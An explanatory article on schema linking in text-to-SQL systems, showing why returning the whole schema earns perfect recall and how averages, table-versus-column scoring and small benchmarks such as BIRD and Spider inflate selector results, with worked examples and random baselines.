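# How returning everything can earn perfect recall, and how such trivial strategies distort language-model evaluation

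## What is schema linking, and how is it scored?

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that relational databases accept. A relational database stores data in tables with named columns, and its schema lists those tables and columns. Schema linking is the step where the system picks the tables and columns needed to answer the question, before a language model writes the query. Researchers commonly score this step by recall, the share of the needed tables and columns that the system picked, even though a system that picks everything always scores 100%.

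### From question to query

A typical system starts with the user's question and the full schema, often with short notes on what the columns contain. A selector cuts the schema down to what looks relevant. A language model then reads the question and the shortened schema and writes SQL, which the system runs on the database. If the query fails to run, some systems send the error back to the model for another attempt. Others, such as the one in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2025), generate several candidate queries and drop the ones that fail to run.

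Selectors choose columns in different ways. In *The Death of Schema Linking?*, Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tested one that asks a model to choose tables and then columns within them, and another that asks the model separately whether each column is relevant. In *RSL-SQL*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) have the model draft a query from the full schema. Their system keeps every column whose name appears in the draft, plus those the model picked directly from the question. Glass and colleagues trained a model to give each column a probability of being relevant. Their selector keeps the columns above a threshold, so it keeps every column if the threshold is low enough.

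The main reason to select from a schema is its size, which differs enormously across the three benchmarks behind most published figures. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, which average 27.6 columns each, small enough to paste into a prompt. BIRD, introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), has 12,751 questions over 95 larger and messier databases, though researchers usually test on its development set of 1,534 questions over 11 databases. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the kind of data that companies keep, and the databases in its 547-task Spider 2.0-Snow set average about 812 columns. Spider 2.0-Snow was very hard when it appeared, but the top entry on the leaderboard at XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site has reached 90.31, compared with 23.58 for an agent built on OpenAI's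 o1-preview.

A schema with thousands of columns may overflow a model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Even when the schema fits, each column adds to the cost of every call, and nearly all of the columns are not needed for a given question. Cao and colleagues counted an average of 76.28 columns in the schema for each BIRD development question and 4.74 in the reference query.

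Irrelevant columns can also mislead the model into filtering or joining on the wrong one. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on BIRD. With a selected schema, GPT-4o-mini answered 51.11% of the development questions correctly, 5.41 percentage points more than with the full schema, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 5.77 points. Neither was a top model at the time, and the strongest models that Maamari and colleagues tested in 2024 did worse with a selector than without one, because the selectors sometimes dropped a column that the query needed.

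### The gold set

To score a selector, an evaluator needs a list of what the selector should have returned. For example, an invented lending library has a database of 8 tables with 5 columns each, for a total of 40 columns.

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| members | member_id, name, town, birth_date, joined_on |
| loans | loan_id, member_id, copy_id, lent_on, returned_on |
| copies | copy_id, book_id, branch_id, shelf, condition |
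| books | book_id, title, publisher, year, language |
| authors | author_id, name, country, birth_year, death_year |
| book_authors | book_id, author_id, role, position, credited_as |
| branches | branch_id, name, address, phone, opened_on |
| staff | staff_id, branch_id, name, job, hired_on |

A librarian asks which members have a book out at the moment. The reference query, written by a human annotator, is:

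```
SELECT DISTINCT members.name
FROM members JOIN loans ON members.member_id = loans.member_id
WHERE loans.returned_on IS NULL
```

The evaluator parses this query and collects every table and column in it. The resulting gold set has 2 tables, members and loans, and 4 columns: members.name, members.member_id, loans.member_id and loans.returned_on. The two member_id columns count separately because they are in different tables.

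Two of the four gold columns match nothing in the librarian's wording and serve only to join the tables. Human annotators tend to forget such columns. When Glass and colleagues compared their parsed gold sets with an earlier, partly manual annotation of Spider, the two differed on 4,816 of 7,000 training questions, mostly over join columns. Parsing is also more accurate than the older shortcut of searching the query text for column names. The shortcut was good enough for training a selector, but in an evaluation, most apparent disagreements with their selector were errors in the gold set.

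A parser still needs a convention for queries that use a table but no particular column, such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM branches` for "How many branches are there?" Glass and colleagues mark the table's first column as gold in such cases, while Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EviLink*, record the table with no gold columns.

Spider 2.0-Snow has public reference queries for only a minority of its tasks. Zheng and colleagues found 120 in their copy. They had a coding agent write queries for the rest, checked the results against the official answers, and obtained gold sets for 517 of the 547 tasks. Anyone who writes the missing queries differently will get somewhat different recall figures for the same selector, and even an official reference query may be only one of several valid ones.

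### The measures, worked on the library

Suppose the selector returns six columns for the librarian's question: members.name, members.member_id, loans.member_id, loans.lent_on, copies.copy_id and copies.book_id. Three of these are among the four gold columns, and the query does not use the other three. The selector missed the fourth gold column, loans.returned_on.

Let *g* be the number of items in the gold set, *r* the number the selector returned, and *h* the number of hits, which are the items in both. In this example, *g* is 4, *r* is 6 and *h* is 3. An evaluator can also count whole tables. The selector returned three tables (members, loans and copies), including both gold tables, so *g* is 2, *r* is 3 and *h* is 2.

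| Measure | Formula for one question | By column | By table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | h / g | 3/4 = 75% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Precision | h / r | 3/6 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 60% | 80% |
| F6 | 37 × precision × recall / (36 × precision + recall) | 74% | 99% |
| Strict recall | 1 if h = g, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. It is the β = 1 case of the general F-score, (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), where a larger β gives recall more weight. In F6, precision has little effect. The column score of 74% is almost the same as the recall of 75%, although half of what the selector returned was useless.

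Strict recall is the share of test questions for which the selector returns the complete gold set. Researchers use it because returning three of four needed columns is usually no better than returning none. *Knapsack Optimization-based Schema Linking for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation* (2025) gives an example much like the library's, in which recall and precision both look good even though the selector missed a column the query needs. Cao and colleagues call the measure the strict recall rate, Maamari and colleagues call it schema linking recall, and *Guided Table Retrieval for Structured Data Search* (2026) calls it "Perfect Recall".

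Execution accuracy grades the end of the pipeline. The evaluator runs the generated query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results:

execution accuracy = questions on which the two results match / all questions

The score depends only on the results a query returns, not on its wording. In the library example, if a model isn't given the loans.returned_on column, its query cannot separate open loans from closed ones. The query will probably list everyone who has ever borrowed anything, and the question scores 0 unless that list happens to be correct.

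Maamari and colleagues treat strict recall as an upper bound on execution accuracy, since a query cannot use a column that the model was not given. In practice, some queries succeed anyway. Glass and colleagues found that when their selector missed at least one gold column, between 16.4% and 39.0% of the generated queries still returned the right result, across four versions of Spider. Sometimes the query contained a correctly guessed column name. Sometimes the model supplied a fact, such as an airport's code, that made a second table unnecessary, and often the result matched by chance. The percentages are rough because each version had only 24 to 55 such questions, but most questions with a missing column did fail.

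### Averages and units

There are two common ways to combine the results of a test's many questions into one recall figure. Say the librarian also asks in which languages the library has books. The gold set is the single column books.language, and the selector returns exactly that. Averaging the two questions' recalls gives (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%. Pooling divides the total number of hits by the total number of gold items, which gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 80%. Pooling gives more weight to questions with large gold sets, which tend to be the complicated ones. Strict recall is 50%, because only one of the two gold sets came back whole. It can never exceed the per-question average, because it counts a question as 1 if its recall is 1 and as 0 otherwise.

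Published papers use both pooling and per-question averaging, sometimes under the same name. Cao and colleagues define "non-strict recall" by pooling, while Zheng and colleagues cite them for the measure but average it per question. The effect of this choice depends on the data. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI research agents find the papers that belong in a survey, the per-question average was 0.5 to 1.7 points above the pooled figure, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. But its main results table computes F1 from pooled recall and averaged precision, so a reader couldn't reproduce that F1 using a single method.

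The choice between scoring tables and scoring columns matters far more. Zheng and colleagues scored the same selections both ways on 95 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with official reference queries. RSL-SQL, a system by Cao and colleagues, returned every gold table on 100% of the tasks and every gold column on 75.79%. Another system, ReFoRCE, returned every gold table on 93.68% and every gold column on 35.79%. Finding the right table is much easier than finding the right columns in it, especially when the table is wide.

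That makes it risky to compare figures from different papers. *Guided Table Retrieval for Structured Data Search* reports 94% precision, 89% recall and 81% strict recall on BIRD, all measured on tables. Cao and colleagues report 94.32% strict recall on BIRD with GPT-4o, measured on columns. A reader who mistook the 81% for a column score would overrate the first system, because a selector that misses a table generally misses the gold columns in it too.

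### A misnamed false positive rate

Maamari and colleagues report a "false positive rate", which they define as the number of irrelevant columns a selector returned divided by the total number of columns it returned. This equals 1 minus precision. In statistics, the false positive rate is instead the number of irrelevant items returned divided by the total number of irrelevant items.

In the library database, the selector returned 6 columns, 3 of them irrelevant, so the false positive rate as Maamari and colleagues define it is 50%. The database has 36 irrelevant columns for this question, so the usual false positive rate is 3/36, or about 8%. If the same selection came from a database of 812 columns, the usual rate would fall to 0.4%, while the rate Maamari and colleagues use would stay at 50%. The usual rate therefore makes almost any selector look good on a large schema, and a reader who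 confuses the two rates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The value a paper reports for the full schema, with no selection, shows which definition it uses. Under the usual definition, that value would be 100%, because every irrelevant column gets through. Maamari and colleagues list 94.62%, so they use the other definition.

Nahid and colleagues copied both the label and the figures. Their "Recall" column also doesn't specify whether a given row contains ordinary or strict recall. For RSL-SQL it has 93.28, which is the strict recall that Cao and colleagues reported; the ordinary recall was 97.29. For a system called CHESS it has 97.12, which matches neither the ordinary recall (94.00) nor the strict recall (89.70) that Cao and colleagues list. The "false positive rate" column can be converted to precision by subtracting each figure from 100, so RSL-SQL's 68.23 means a precision of about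 32%.

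## Why does passing the whole schema give perfect recall?

A system that returns the whole schema gets perfect recall without reading the question, because recall takes no account of the irrelevant items returned.

### The proof

For any one question, recall is *h* / *g*, where *h* is the number of gold items returned and *g* is the number of gold items in the reference query. Adding an item to the returned set raises *h* by one if the item is gold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Since *g* is fixed, recall never falls. The whole schema contains every gold item, so returning it makes *h* equal to *g* and recall equal to 1.

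This argument applies beyond databases, and document search researchers have known it for decades. Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, noted that retrieving everything gives 100% recall but "defeats the purpose of a retrieval system".

In the library example, enlarging the six-column selection for the question about open loans has these effects:

| Columns returned | Hits | Recall | Strict recall | Precision |
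|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 6 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| Those 6 and loans.returned_on | 4 | 100% | 1 | 57% |
| All 40 | 4 | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The seventh column made the selection complete. The other 33 are useless for this question, but they cost nothing in recall.

Returning more items can't lower strict recall either, because a system that has already returned the whole gold set still has all of it after adding more. This holds for each question, so it also holds for the average over a test.

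Strict recall is much harder to earn by luck, however. A random half of the library's 40 columns has an expected recall of 50%, but only a 5% chance of including all four gold columns. Even a selector that drops four columns at random keeps all the gold columns only 64% of the time. Only the full schema is certain to omit nothing, so a measure that penalizes omissions more heavily makes it look better relative to real selectors.

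*Knapsack Optimization-based Schema Linking for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation* proposes Recall+, a measure that penalizes omissions. It multiplies a question's recall by 1 if the selection includes every gold element and by 0 otherwise. This gives the same result as strict recall, so the full schema still scores 1. The paper pairs it with Precision+, which multiplies precision by the same factor. On BIRD columns, a selector called CodeS-SL had the highest Recall+ in the comparison, 85.14, but its Precision+ was 18.65. The paper's own selector ranked second on Recall+, with 81.29, but had a Precision+ of 53.53.

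### A tie between the best selector and no selector

Cao and colleagues compared selectors on the BIRD development set and added two reference rows to their results table, one for the full schema and one for the gold set. They pooled recall over all questions. The last two columns of the results table give the average number of database tables and columns passed on.

| Selection | Recall | Strict recall | Tables | Columns |
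|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 100 | 100 | 7.44 | 76.28 |
| Gold set | 100 | 100 | 1.94 | 4.74 |
| CHESS | 94.00 | 89.70 | 1.92 | 4.47 |
| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | 97.69 | 94.32 | 5.40 | 13.02 |
| RSL-SQL, picks from the question only | 90.04 | 84.74 | 3.43 | 9.12 |
| RSL-SQL, names in the draft query only | 95.54 | 90.48 | 5.31 | 10.29 |

Passing the full schema involves no selection and keeps 16 times as many columns as the gold set, which is the best possible selection. Both score 100 on recall and strict recall, so a reader who sees only those figures can't tell them apart and would rank both above every real selector. RSL-SQL removed 83% of the columns but scored 2.31 points lower than the full schema on recall and 5.68 points lower on strict recall.

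The rows for the two halves of RSL-SQL illustrate the proof. The complete system returns every column that either half returns, so its recall could not have been lower than either half's. Adding a few random columns to any selector's output could not lower recall either. The merger in RSL-SQL is impressive because it raised strict recall by 3.84 points over the better half with fewer than three extra columns per question.

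The CHESS row is hard to believe. If CHESS found 94% of the 4.74 gold columns per question, it found 4.46, but it returned only 4.47 columns, so almost every one would have to be gold. Cao and colleagues took recall figures for earlier systems from previous studies, so the row may combine measurements from different sets of questions.

Buckland and Gey show why returning every document gives perfect recall however good or bad the search is. In their example, a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 relevant ones. A perfect search returns all the relevant documents first, a random search returns documents in random order, and a "perverse" search returns all the irrelevant ones first. After 100 documents, recall is 100% for the perfect search, about 10% for the random one and zero for the perverse one. After all 1,000 documents, recall is 100% for all three.

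### What the full schema's precision measures

Precision does separate the full schema from the gold set, but the full schema's precision says nothing about a selector's skill. When a system returns everything, the number of hits is the size of the gold set and the number of returned items is the size of the schema:

precision of the full schema = gold items / all items in the schema

The full schema's precision is the proportion of the schema that is relevant, which Buckland and Gey call generality. It depends on the database and the question. In the library database, it is 4/40, or 10%, for the question about open loans and 1/40, or 2.5%, for the question about languages.

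By the averages that Cao and colleagues report for BIRD, a query needs 4.74 of 76.28 columns, so passing the whole schema has a precision of about 6%. This is close to the 5.4% implied by the full-schema row that Maamari and colleagues report. A query needs 1.94 of 7.44 tables, or 26%, so the same strategy looks about four times as precise when an evaluator counts tables instead of columns.

Generality is also the precision that random picking earns on average, whatever the number of items picked, so a selector has to exceed it to show any skill. One equation in Buckland and Gey connects the quantities:

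precision = recall × generality / share of the schema returned

RSL-SQL with GPT-4o returned about 17% of the columns with a recall of 97.69%. Its precision was therefore about 36%, nearly six times that of the full schema. These precision figures are rough estimates because they come from averages over questions with very different schemas.

### Which metrics have this fault?

Other metrics have this fault too. A metric has it when an output chosen without reading the question scores at or near the maximum. The rule that produces such an output is a trivial strategy, because it does none of the work the test is supposed to measure.

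Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, call a binary classifier input-independent if the label it gives each case, 1 or 0, does not depend on the contents of the case. They argue that any new model should at least beat such a classifier, since the model has information that the classifier ignores. Schema linking is a binary classification task if a selector labels each column 1 for "keep" or 0 for "drop". Passing on the full schema is then an input-independent strategy, since it labels every column 1.

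The best rule that ignores its input is usually easy to find. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) derives it for many common measures and shows that in most situations it gives all, or almost all, examples the same label. An evaluator can therefore catch many weak metrics by scoring just two outputs, one that includes everything and one that is empty.

The rule must be the same for all questions, or every metric would fail the test, because some fixed output is perfect for any single question. On the question about open loans, a rule that always returned the four gold columns would get full marks by accident. Pries and colleagues compare this to a broken clock, which shows the right time twice a day. To correct for it, they average a classifier's score over random reorderings of the test cases, so that a list of labels gains nothing by happening to fit one order. The four-column rule fails when the librarian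 asks about languages, but returning everything gets perfect recall on any question about any database.

A trivial strategy can come close to a perfect score on a metric such as accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly. According to an online textbook from Stanford NLP, over 99.9% of documents are normally irrelevant to a given search, so a system that labels every document irrelevant is almost always right. On BIRD, a selector that returned no columns would label about 94% of them correctly.

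A metric can make a selector look better than it is even when no trivial strategy scores well on it. The *Knapsack Optimization* paper criticizes AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant column gets a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Most columns are obviously irrelevant, so a model can reach a high AUC by handling the easy cases well. But a selector that gives every column the same score has an AUC of only 50%, and it can't do much better without distinguishing some relevant columns from irrelevant ones.

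### Tuning a selector on recall alone

The fault is most harmful when developers use recall to choose a selector's settings. Many selectors have a threshold, a maximum number of items or a prompt instruction that controls how much they return. If loosening the setting only adds items, recall cannot fall, so a search for the highest recall will end at the loosest setting, even if nobody intended to game the measure.

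Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL*, measured what this costs. Their selector ranks tables by how similar their descriptions are to the question, looks for the point where the similarity scores level off, and cuts the list near there. It can then add tables that are linked to the chosen ones. A single parameter moves the cutoff up or down the list. They tested 500 questions on each of three pools of tables, and reported what it took to reach at least 99% recall:

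| Pool | Tables in the pool | Average tables returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BIRD database at a time | 3 to 13 | 6.9 | 35% |
| Eleven BIRD databases merged | 74 | 10.4 | 26% |
| Spider training databases merged | 546 | 134 | 2% |

On the 74-table pool, with one round of linked tables added, loosening the cutoff raised recall from 82% to 100% but lowered precision from 57% to 3%. On the 546-table pool, recall reached 100% only when precision was near zero, and at the loosest settings the selector returned almost the entire pool. The questions for the two pools come from different benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference.

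The single-database result looks much better, but 6.9 tables is not far below the full schema, which averages 7.44 tables across BIRD development questions. Picariello and colleagues warn that their method may return most or all of the candidates when the list is short. Their default cutoff is much tighter than the one that maximises recall.

Prompts and matching rules can also lead a system to return more of the schema than a query needs. In EviLink, Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to keep any item it is uncertain about, and the system also keeps any item still in doubt when the model runs out of turns. In RSL-SQL, Cao and colleagues chose to match column names in the draft query, although a parser would have returned fewer irrelevant columns. In the library database, if the draft contained members.name, this rule would also select authors.name, branches.name and staff.name. The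 rule probably helps explain why RSL-SQL's selections on BIRD include columns from an average of 5.40 out of 7.44 tables, when the reference queries need only 1.94.

These are reasonable choices, because a missing column usually ruins the query and an extra one often does not. But adding columns never lowers recall, so a developer can't use recall alone to decide when to stop. EviLink considers several possible queries for each question and keeps the columns that any of them might need. When Zheng and colleagues removed this feature in a test on BIRD, strict recall fell from 92.57% to 79.92%, but precision rose from 56.13% to 77.89%. A developer who tracked only recall would have seen that the feature helped, but not that it lowered precision.

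Zheng and colleagues also ran eight systems on BIRD with the same language model. AutoLink (2025) had the highest strict recall, 98.89%, with 11.39% precision. LinkAlign was second, with 95.11% strict recall and 10.68% precision, and EviLink was third, with 93.22% strict recall and 51.58% precision. Returning the full schema on BIRD gives about 6% precision, so by Buckland and Gey's equation AutoLink returned roughly half of the typical schema.

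### Recall beside the size of the selection

Researchers who report recall can fairly reply that it isn't meant to be read on its own. The Stanford NLP textbook presents precision and recall as a pair because people want different balances of the two. Web users want a first page of relevant results and don't care what they miss, while paralegals and intelligence analysts will read much irrelevant material to miss as little as possible. A model's task of writing a correct query is closer to the paralegal's, so it makes sense to put recall first.

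Cao and colleagues follow this approach. They aim to maximise strict recall while keeping the selection "as small as possible", and their abstract reports both the 94% strict recall and the 83% reduction in columns. *APEX-SQL* (2026) reports precision and F1 alongside strict recall, although F-scores have their own weaknesses.

*AutoLink* plots strict recall against the number of columns returned. At the same average number of columns, the system has higher strict recall than two retrieval models, so its advantage over them cannot come from returning more columns. Two other systems, which select columns by repeatedly querying a language model, could not be compared this way because they offer no fine control over how many columns they return.

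The reply is convincing for papers that print both numbers, but later authors can copy one without the other. Cao and colleagues' table of RSL-SQL results also lists the strict recall of four selectors from Maamari and colleagues, but not their set sizes or precision. HySCSL, the best of the four at 90.36%, appears slightly better than CHESS at 89.70%. Maamari and colleagues' original paper reported that 82.08% of the columns HySCSL returned were irrelevant. For the selector with the lowest strict recall of the four, 77.44%, the figure was only 9.79%.

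## How can an average hide questions on which nothing was selected?

A selector can benefit from the flaw in recall without always returning the whole schema. Many selectors return a fixed number of tables, so when a database has no more tables than that, they return all of them. On these pass-through questions, the selector earns full recall without ruling out any tables. An average over the whole test combines them with questions where the selector had to leave something out, and doesn't show how many of each there were.

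### A limit of six tables on BIRD

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Far Do On-Prem Open LLMs Get on Text-to-SQL?*, tested whether schema linking helps open-weight language models that organisations can run on their own hardware. The tests ran two linkers on all 1,534 BIRD development questions. The lexical linker matches words in the question against the schema. The embedding linker converts the question and each table into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeps the six tables whose vectors are closest to the question's.

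The embedding linker looked better than the lexical linker. Its table recall, averaged over all questions, was 96.53%, compared with 93.95%, and its strict recall was 91.66%, compared with 87.22%.

However, a limit of six has no effect on a database with six tables or fewer. *DFIN-SQL* (Volvovsky, Marcassa and Panbiharwala, 2024) lists the size of each BIRD development database, and five of the eleven are that small, with 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 tables. Those five databases supply 652 of the questions, or 42.5%, and the embedding linker returned the full schema for all 652. On the other 882 questions, where it had to drop tables, Beskorovainyi reports a recall of 94.10% for the embedding linker and 93.77% for the lexical one, which cuts the embedding linker's lead from 2.58 points to 0.33.

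### Splitting the average

Let *w* be the share of pass-through questions in the test. The average recall is then:

overall recall = w × (recall on pass-through questions) + (1 − w) × (recall on pruned questions)

The same formula works for strict recall. For pooled recall, *w* has to be the share of gold items that belong to pass-through questions.

Beskorovainyi doesn't give either linker's recall on the 652 questions alone, but it can be calculated from the other figures with the formula. In this table, "pass-through" refers to what the embedding linker did; the lexical linker processed all the questions as usual.

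| Questions | Share | Embedding recall | Lexical recall | Lead | Contribution to the overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through (652) | 42.5% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 5.6 | 2.39 |
| Pruned (882) | 57.5% | 94.10% | 93.77% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| All (1,534) | 100% | 96.53% | 93.95% | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The pruned questions contribute only 0.19 points of the 2.58-point lead. The other 93% comes from questions on which the embedding linker returned everything. These questions weren't much easier, since the lexical linker had nearly the same recall on both groups.

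By the proof in the previous section, recall on pass-through questions should be exactly 100%, and Beskorovainyi doesn't explain the missing 0.2 points. That gap is equivalent to missing everything on little more than one of the 652 questions. A full schema can't omit a real table, so the most likely cause is errors in a few gold sets. For example, a parser might mistake the name of a temporary result inside a query for a table.

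Strict recall changes more. The embedding linker kept every gold table on 1,406 of the 1,534 questions, which is the published 91.66%. If those 1,406 include all 652 pass-through questions, the linker succeeded on 754 of the 882 pruned questions, or 85.5%. A few faulty gold sets would raise this figure slightly. Someone with a ten-table database would expect from the published figure that the linker would lose a needed table on one question in twelve, but on the BIRD databases where it dropped anything, it lost one on about one question in seven.

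The average also affected the choice of the limit. According to the first version of the paper, dated June 2026, Beskorovainyi chose a limit of six tables to reach at least 95% table recall. The linker met that target overall but missed it on the questions where it dropped tables. Because 42.5% of the questions scored full marks automatically, the average could reach 95% with recall of only about 91.3% on the rest. Beskorovainyi also notes that the limit was chosen using the test questions, which if anything favours the embedding linker.

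### The accuracy tests

Beskorovainyi added the embedding linker because a critic could blame weak word matching for lexical linking's failure to improve execution accuracy. In the June version, the answer to that objection was that a linker with 96.5% recall didn't help either. An October revision added separate figures for the 882 questions. These weaken the answer, because the embedding linker was hardly better than the lexical one where it selected anything.

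Three models ran with both linkers:

| Model | No linking | Lexical | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.50% | 53.46% | 54.11% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.73% | 25.42% | 22.62% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 26.27% | 26.34% | 25.68% |

Beskorovainyi compared each pair of settings with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions answered correctly under one setting and incorrectly under the other. The study made 30 such comparisons, so "significant" below means significant after correction for the number of tests.

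Neither linker significantly improved accuracy for any model, including four others that ran only with the lexical linker. The largest change, a loss of 4.24 points for Llama-3.3-70B with lexical linking, was significant. With embedding linking, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained 33 correct answers and lost 39, a net change of −0.39 points (p = 0.56 before the correction). If linking had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur more than half the time.

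CodeLlama-7B did significantly worse with the embedding linker than with the lexical linker (by 2.80 points, p = 0.014 after the correction), even though the embedding linker had higher recall. CodeLlama-13B showed a smaller gap in the same direction, which could easily be chance. The lexical linker possibly did better because it passes on less. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it cut the average question from 421 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 355, while the embedding linker cut it only to 393. A weak model may gain more from a shorter prompt than it loses from an occasional missing table. But this is a guess, because CodeLlama-7B's gain from lexical linking over no linking was not significant.

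Pass-through questions also dilute these comparisons. On those 652 questions, embedding linking and no linking give the model the same tables, so any difference in its answers should be noise. If Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's net loss of six questions came entirely from the other 882, the loss on those was 0.68 points, still within the margin of about one point that Beskorovainyi attributes to variation between runs.

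On 42.5% of the questions, the comparison between the two linkers is really between lexical linking and no linking. Where both linkers were selecting, neither had much better recall than the other, so the experiment can't establish whether a linker with much better recall would raise accuracy. It does clearly show that one selector can have higher average recall than another and lower execution accuracy.

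The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger. But the recall figures don't depend on the model, because both linkers finish before it starts writing SQL.

### What would six random tables score?

Even on the pruned questions, a limit of six tables makes high recall easy. The library database has eight tables, and the question about open loans needs two of them, members and loans. A selector that picks six tables at random omits one of 28 possible pairs. In 15 of these pairs neither table is gold, so recall is 100%. In 12 pairs one table is gold, so recall is 50%, and in the last pair both are gold, so recall is zero. Average recall is 75%, and strict recall is 15/28, or about 54%.

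In general, suppose a selector draws *k* tables at random from a database of *N* tables, and the query needs *g* of them. Each gold table has a *k*/*N* chance of being in the draw, so:

expected recall = k / N

expected strict recall = C(N − g, k − g) / C(N, k)

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. The second formula divides the number of draws that contain all *g* gold tables by the number of possible draws. It applies when *k* is at least *g* and no larger than *N*. If the limit exceeds *N*, the selector returns everything, and both measures are 100%.

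Applying the formulas to the database sizes that Volvovsky and colleagues list, with a limit of six and two gold tables, gives:

| Tables in the database | BIRD development databases | Expected recall | Expected strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 86% | 71% |
| 8 | 3 | 75% | 54% |
| 10 | 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 13 | 1 | 46% | 19% |

A selector that ignored the question and drew six tables at random would have an average expected recall of 69.5% on the six larger databases, if each counts equally. Including the pass-through questions raises its recall over the whole test to 0.425 × 100% + 0.575 × 69.5%, or about 82%. Its strict recall over the whole test would be about 70% if every question needed two tables.

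The embedding linker's 96.53% looks much less impressive compared with 82% than with zero. But the linker does have skill, since it reached 94.10% on the pruned questions, about 25 points above random picking. The lexical linker has no fixed limit of six tables, so a random baseline for it would have to return as many tables as the linker does.

### Why small benchmarks invite the problem

Databases in the most popular benchmarks are so small that an ordinary limit on selected tables often covers them all. Richardson (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering*, gives a median of four tables per database for Spider and eight for BIRD. A selector that returns four tables would therefore return the full schema for at least half of the Spider databases. In a database of BIRD's median size, four randomly chosen tables have an expected recall of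 only 50%, and they include both tables of a two-table gold set about 21% of the time.

Richardson studied questions that need at least two tables. The median question needed two in both benchmarks, which is half of a typical Spider schema. In Spider, 11.0% of the queries needed every table in the schema, compared with 0.8% in BIRD. Returning everything is correct for those queries, so precision on them can't expose a selector that always does so. Richardson calls the selection problem on Spider "close to degenerate" but includes the benchmark because it is standard.

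Small databases can also hide a real difference between two selectors. Richardson compared one that scores each table separately with one that also uses foreign keys, the declared links between tables. The links can rescue a table that matches the question poorly but connects two tables that match it well. Both selectors returned a fixed number of tables from databases that they hadn't seen in training. Their strict recall was:

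| Tables returned | BIRD, separate scores | BIRD, with links | Spider, separate scores | Spider, with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 74.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 86.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 91.1% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 93.7% | 99.8% | 100% |

On BIRD, using the links added 4.8 points when the selectors returned four tables but only 0.6 points when they returned six. Beskorovainyi's limit was also six, which would have made it hard for that test to distinguish two linkers even if one was clearly better at ranking tables.

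Richardson then split the BIRD results for three tables by database size. With the links, strict recall fell by 2.2 points on databases of up to four tables and by 2.4 points on those with five or six, but rose by 8.8 points on those with seven to nine and by 6.8 points on larger ones. The overall gain was 3.6 points, which does not match the change in any of these groups. This average understated the benefit on the databases where selection matters most, whereas the average in Beskorovainyi's test overstated a linker's advantage.

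A limit on columns has the same effect as a limit on tables. *DFIN-SQL* chooses tables first and then keeps the columns most similar to the question. Volvovsky and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 columns and chose 15, the loosest. The limit seems to apply to each table separately, since they note that a table with fewer columns than the limit keeps them all. In four of the eleven BIRD development databases, no table has more than 12 columns, so the column step would remove nothing.

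### The same selectors on larger schemas

Enlarging the databases is one way to test how much a selector's performance depends on their small size. Luoma and Kumar (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Schema Subsetting*, found that nine of BIRD's eleven development databases have fewer than 100 columns. They built an extension called BigBird by having a language model invent extra tables until each database had thousands of columns. They told the model not to duplicate existing information, so that the original questions and reference queries would still be valid.

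Luoma and Kumar ran published selectors, and one of their own called SKALPEL, on databases from several benchmarks, grouped by size. These are the results for three systems on databases with fewer than 100 columns and on databases with 2,500 to 50,000, a group that includes BigBird:

| System | Small: share of tables returned | Small: table recall | Very large: share of tables returned | Very large: table recall |
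|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crush4SQL | 83% | 98% | 2% | 34% |
| RSL-SQL | 74% | 99% | 24% | 98% |
| SKALPEL | 82% | 96% | 23% | 94% |

On small databases, the three systems' recall scores are within three points, and a reader who saw only their recall would think them about equally good. On very large databases, Crush4SQL finds about a third of the gold tables, while the other two still find nearly all. RSL-SQL's figure excludes some of the largest schemas because they exceeded its model's context window.

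Picking *k* of *N* tables at random gives an expected recall of *k*/*N*, which is the share of tables returned. On the small databases, random selections of the same size as each system's would have scored 74% to 83%, so most of each system's recall there required no skill. On the very large databases, Crush4SQL's recall fell to 34% because it returned a far smaller share of the schema, but its lead over random picking grew from 15 points to 32.

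Reporting the average share returned is much better than reporting recall alone, but the average can also hide pass-through questions. On small databases, SKALPEL returned an average of 82% of the tables. It might have dropped about a fifth of the tables on every question, or returned all of them on most questions and only a few on the rest. Only a count of the pass-through questions can distinguish these cases.

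## Is passing the whole schema a bad strategy?

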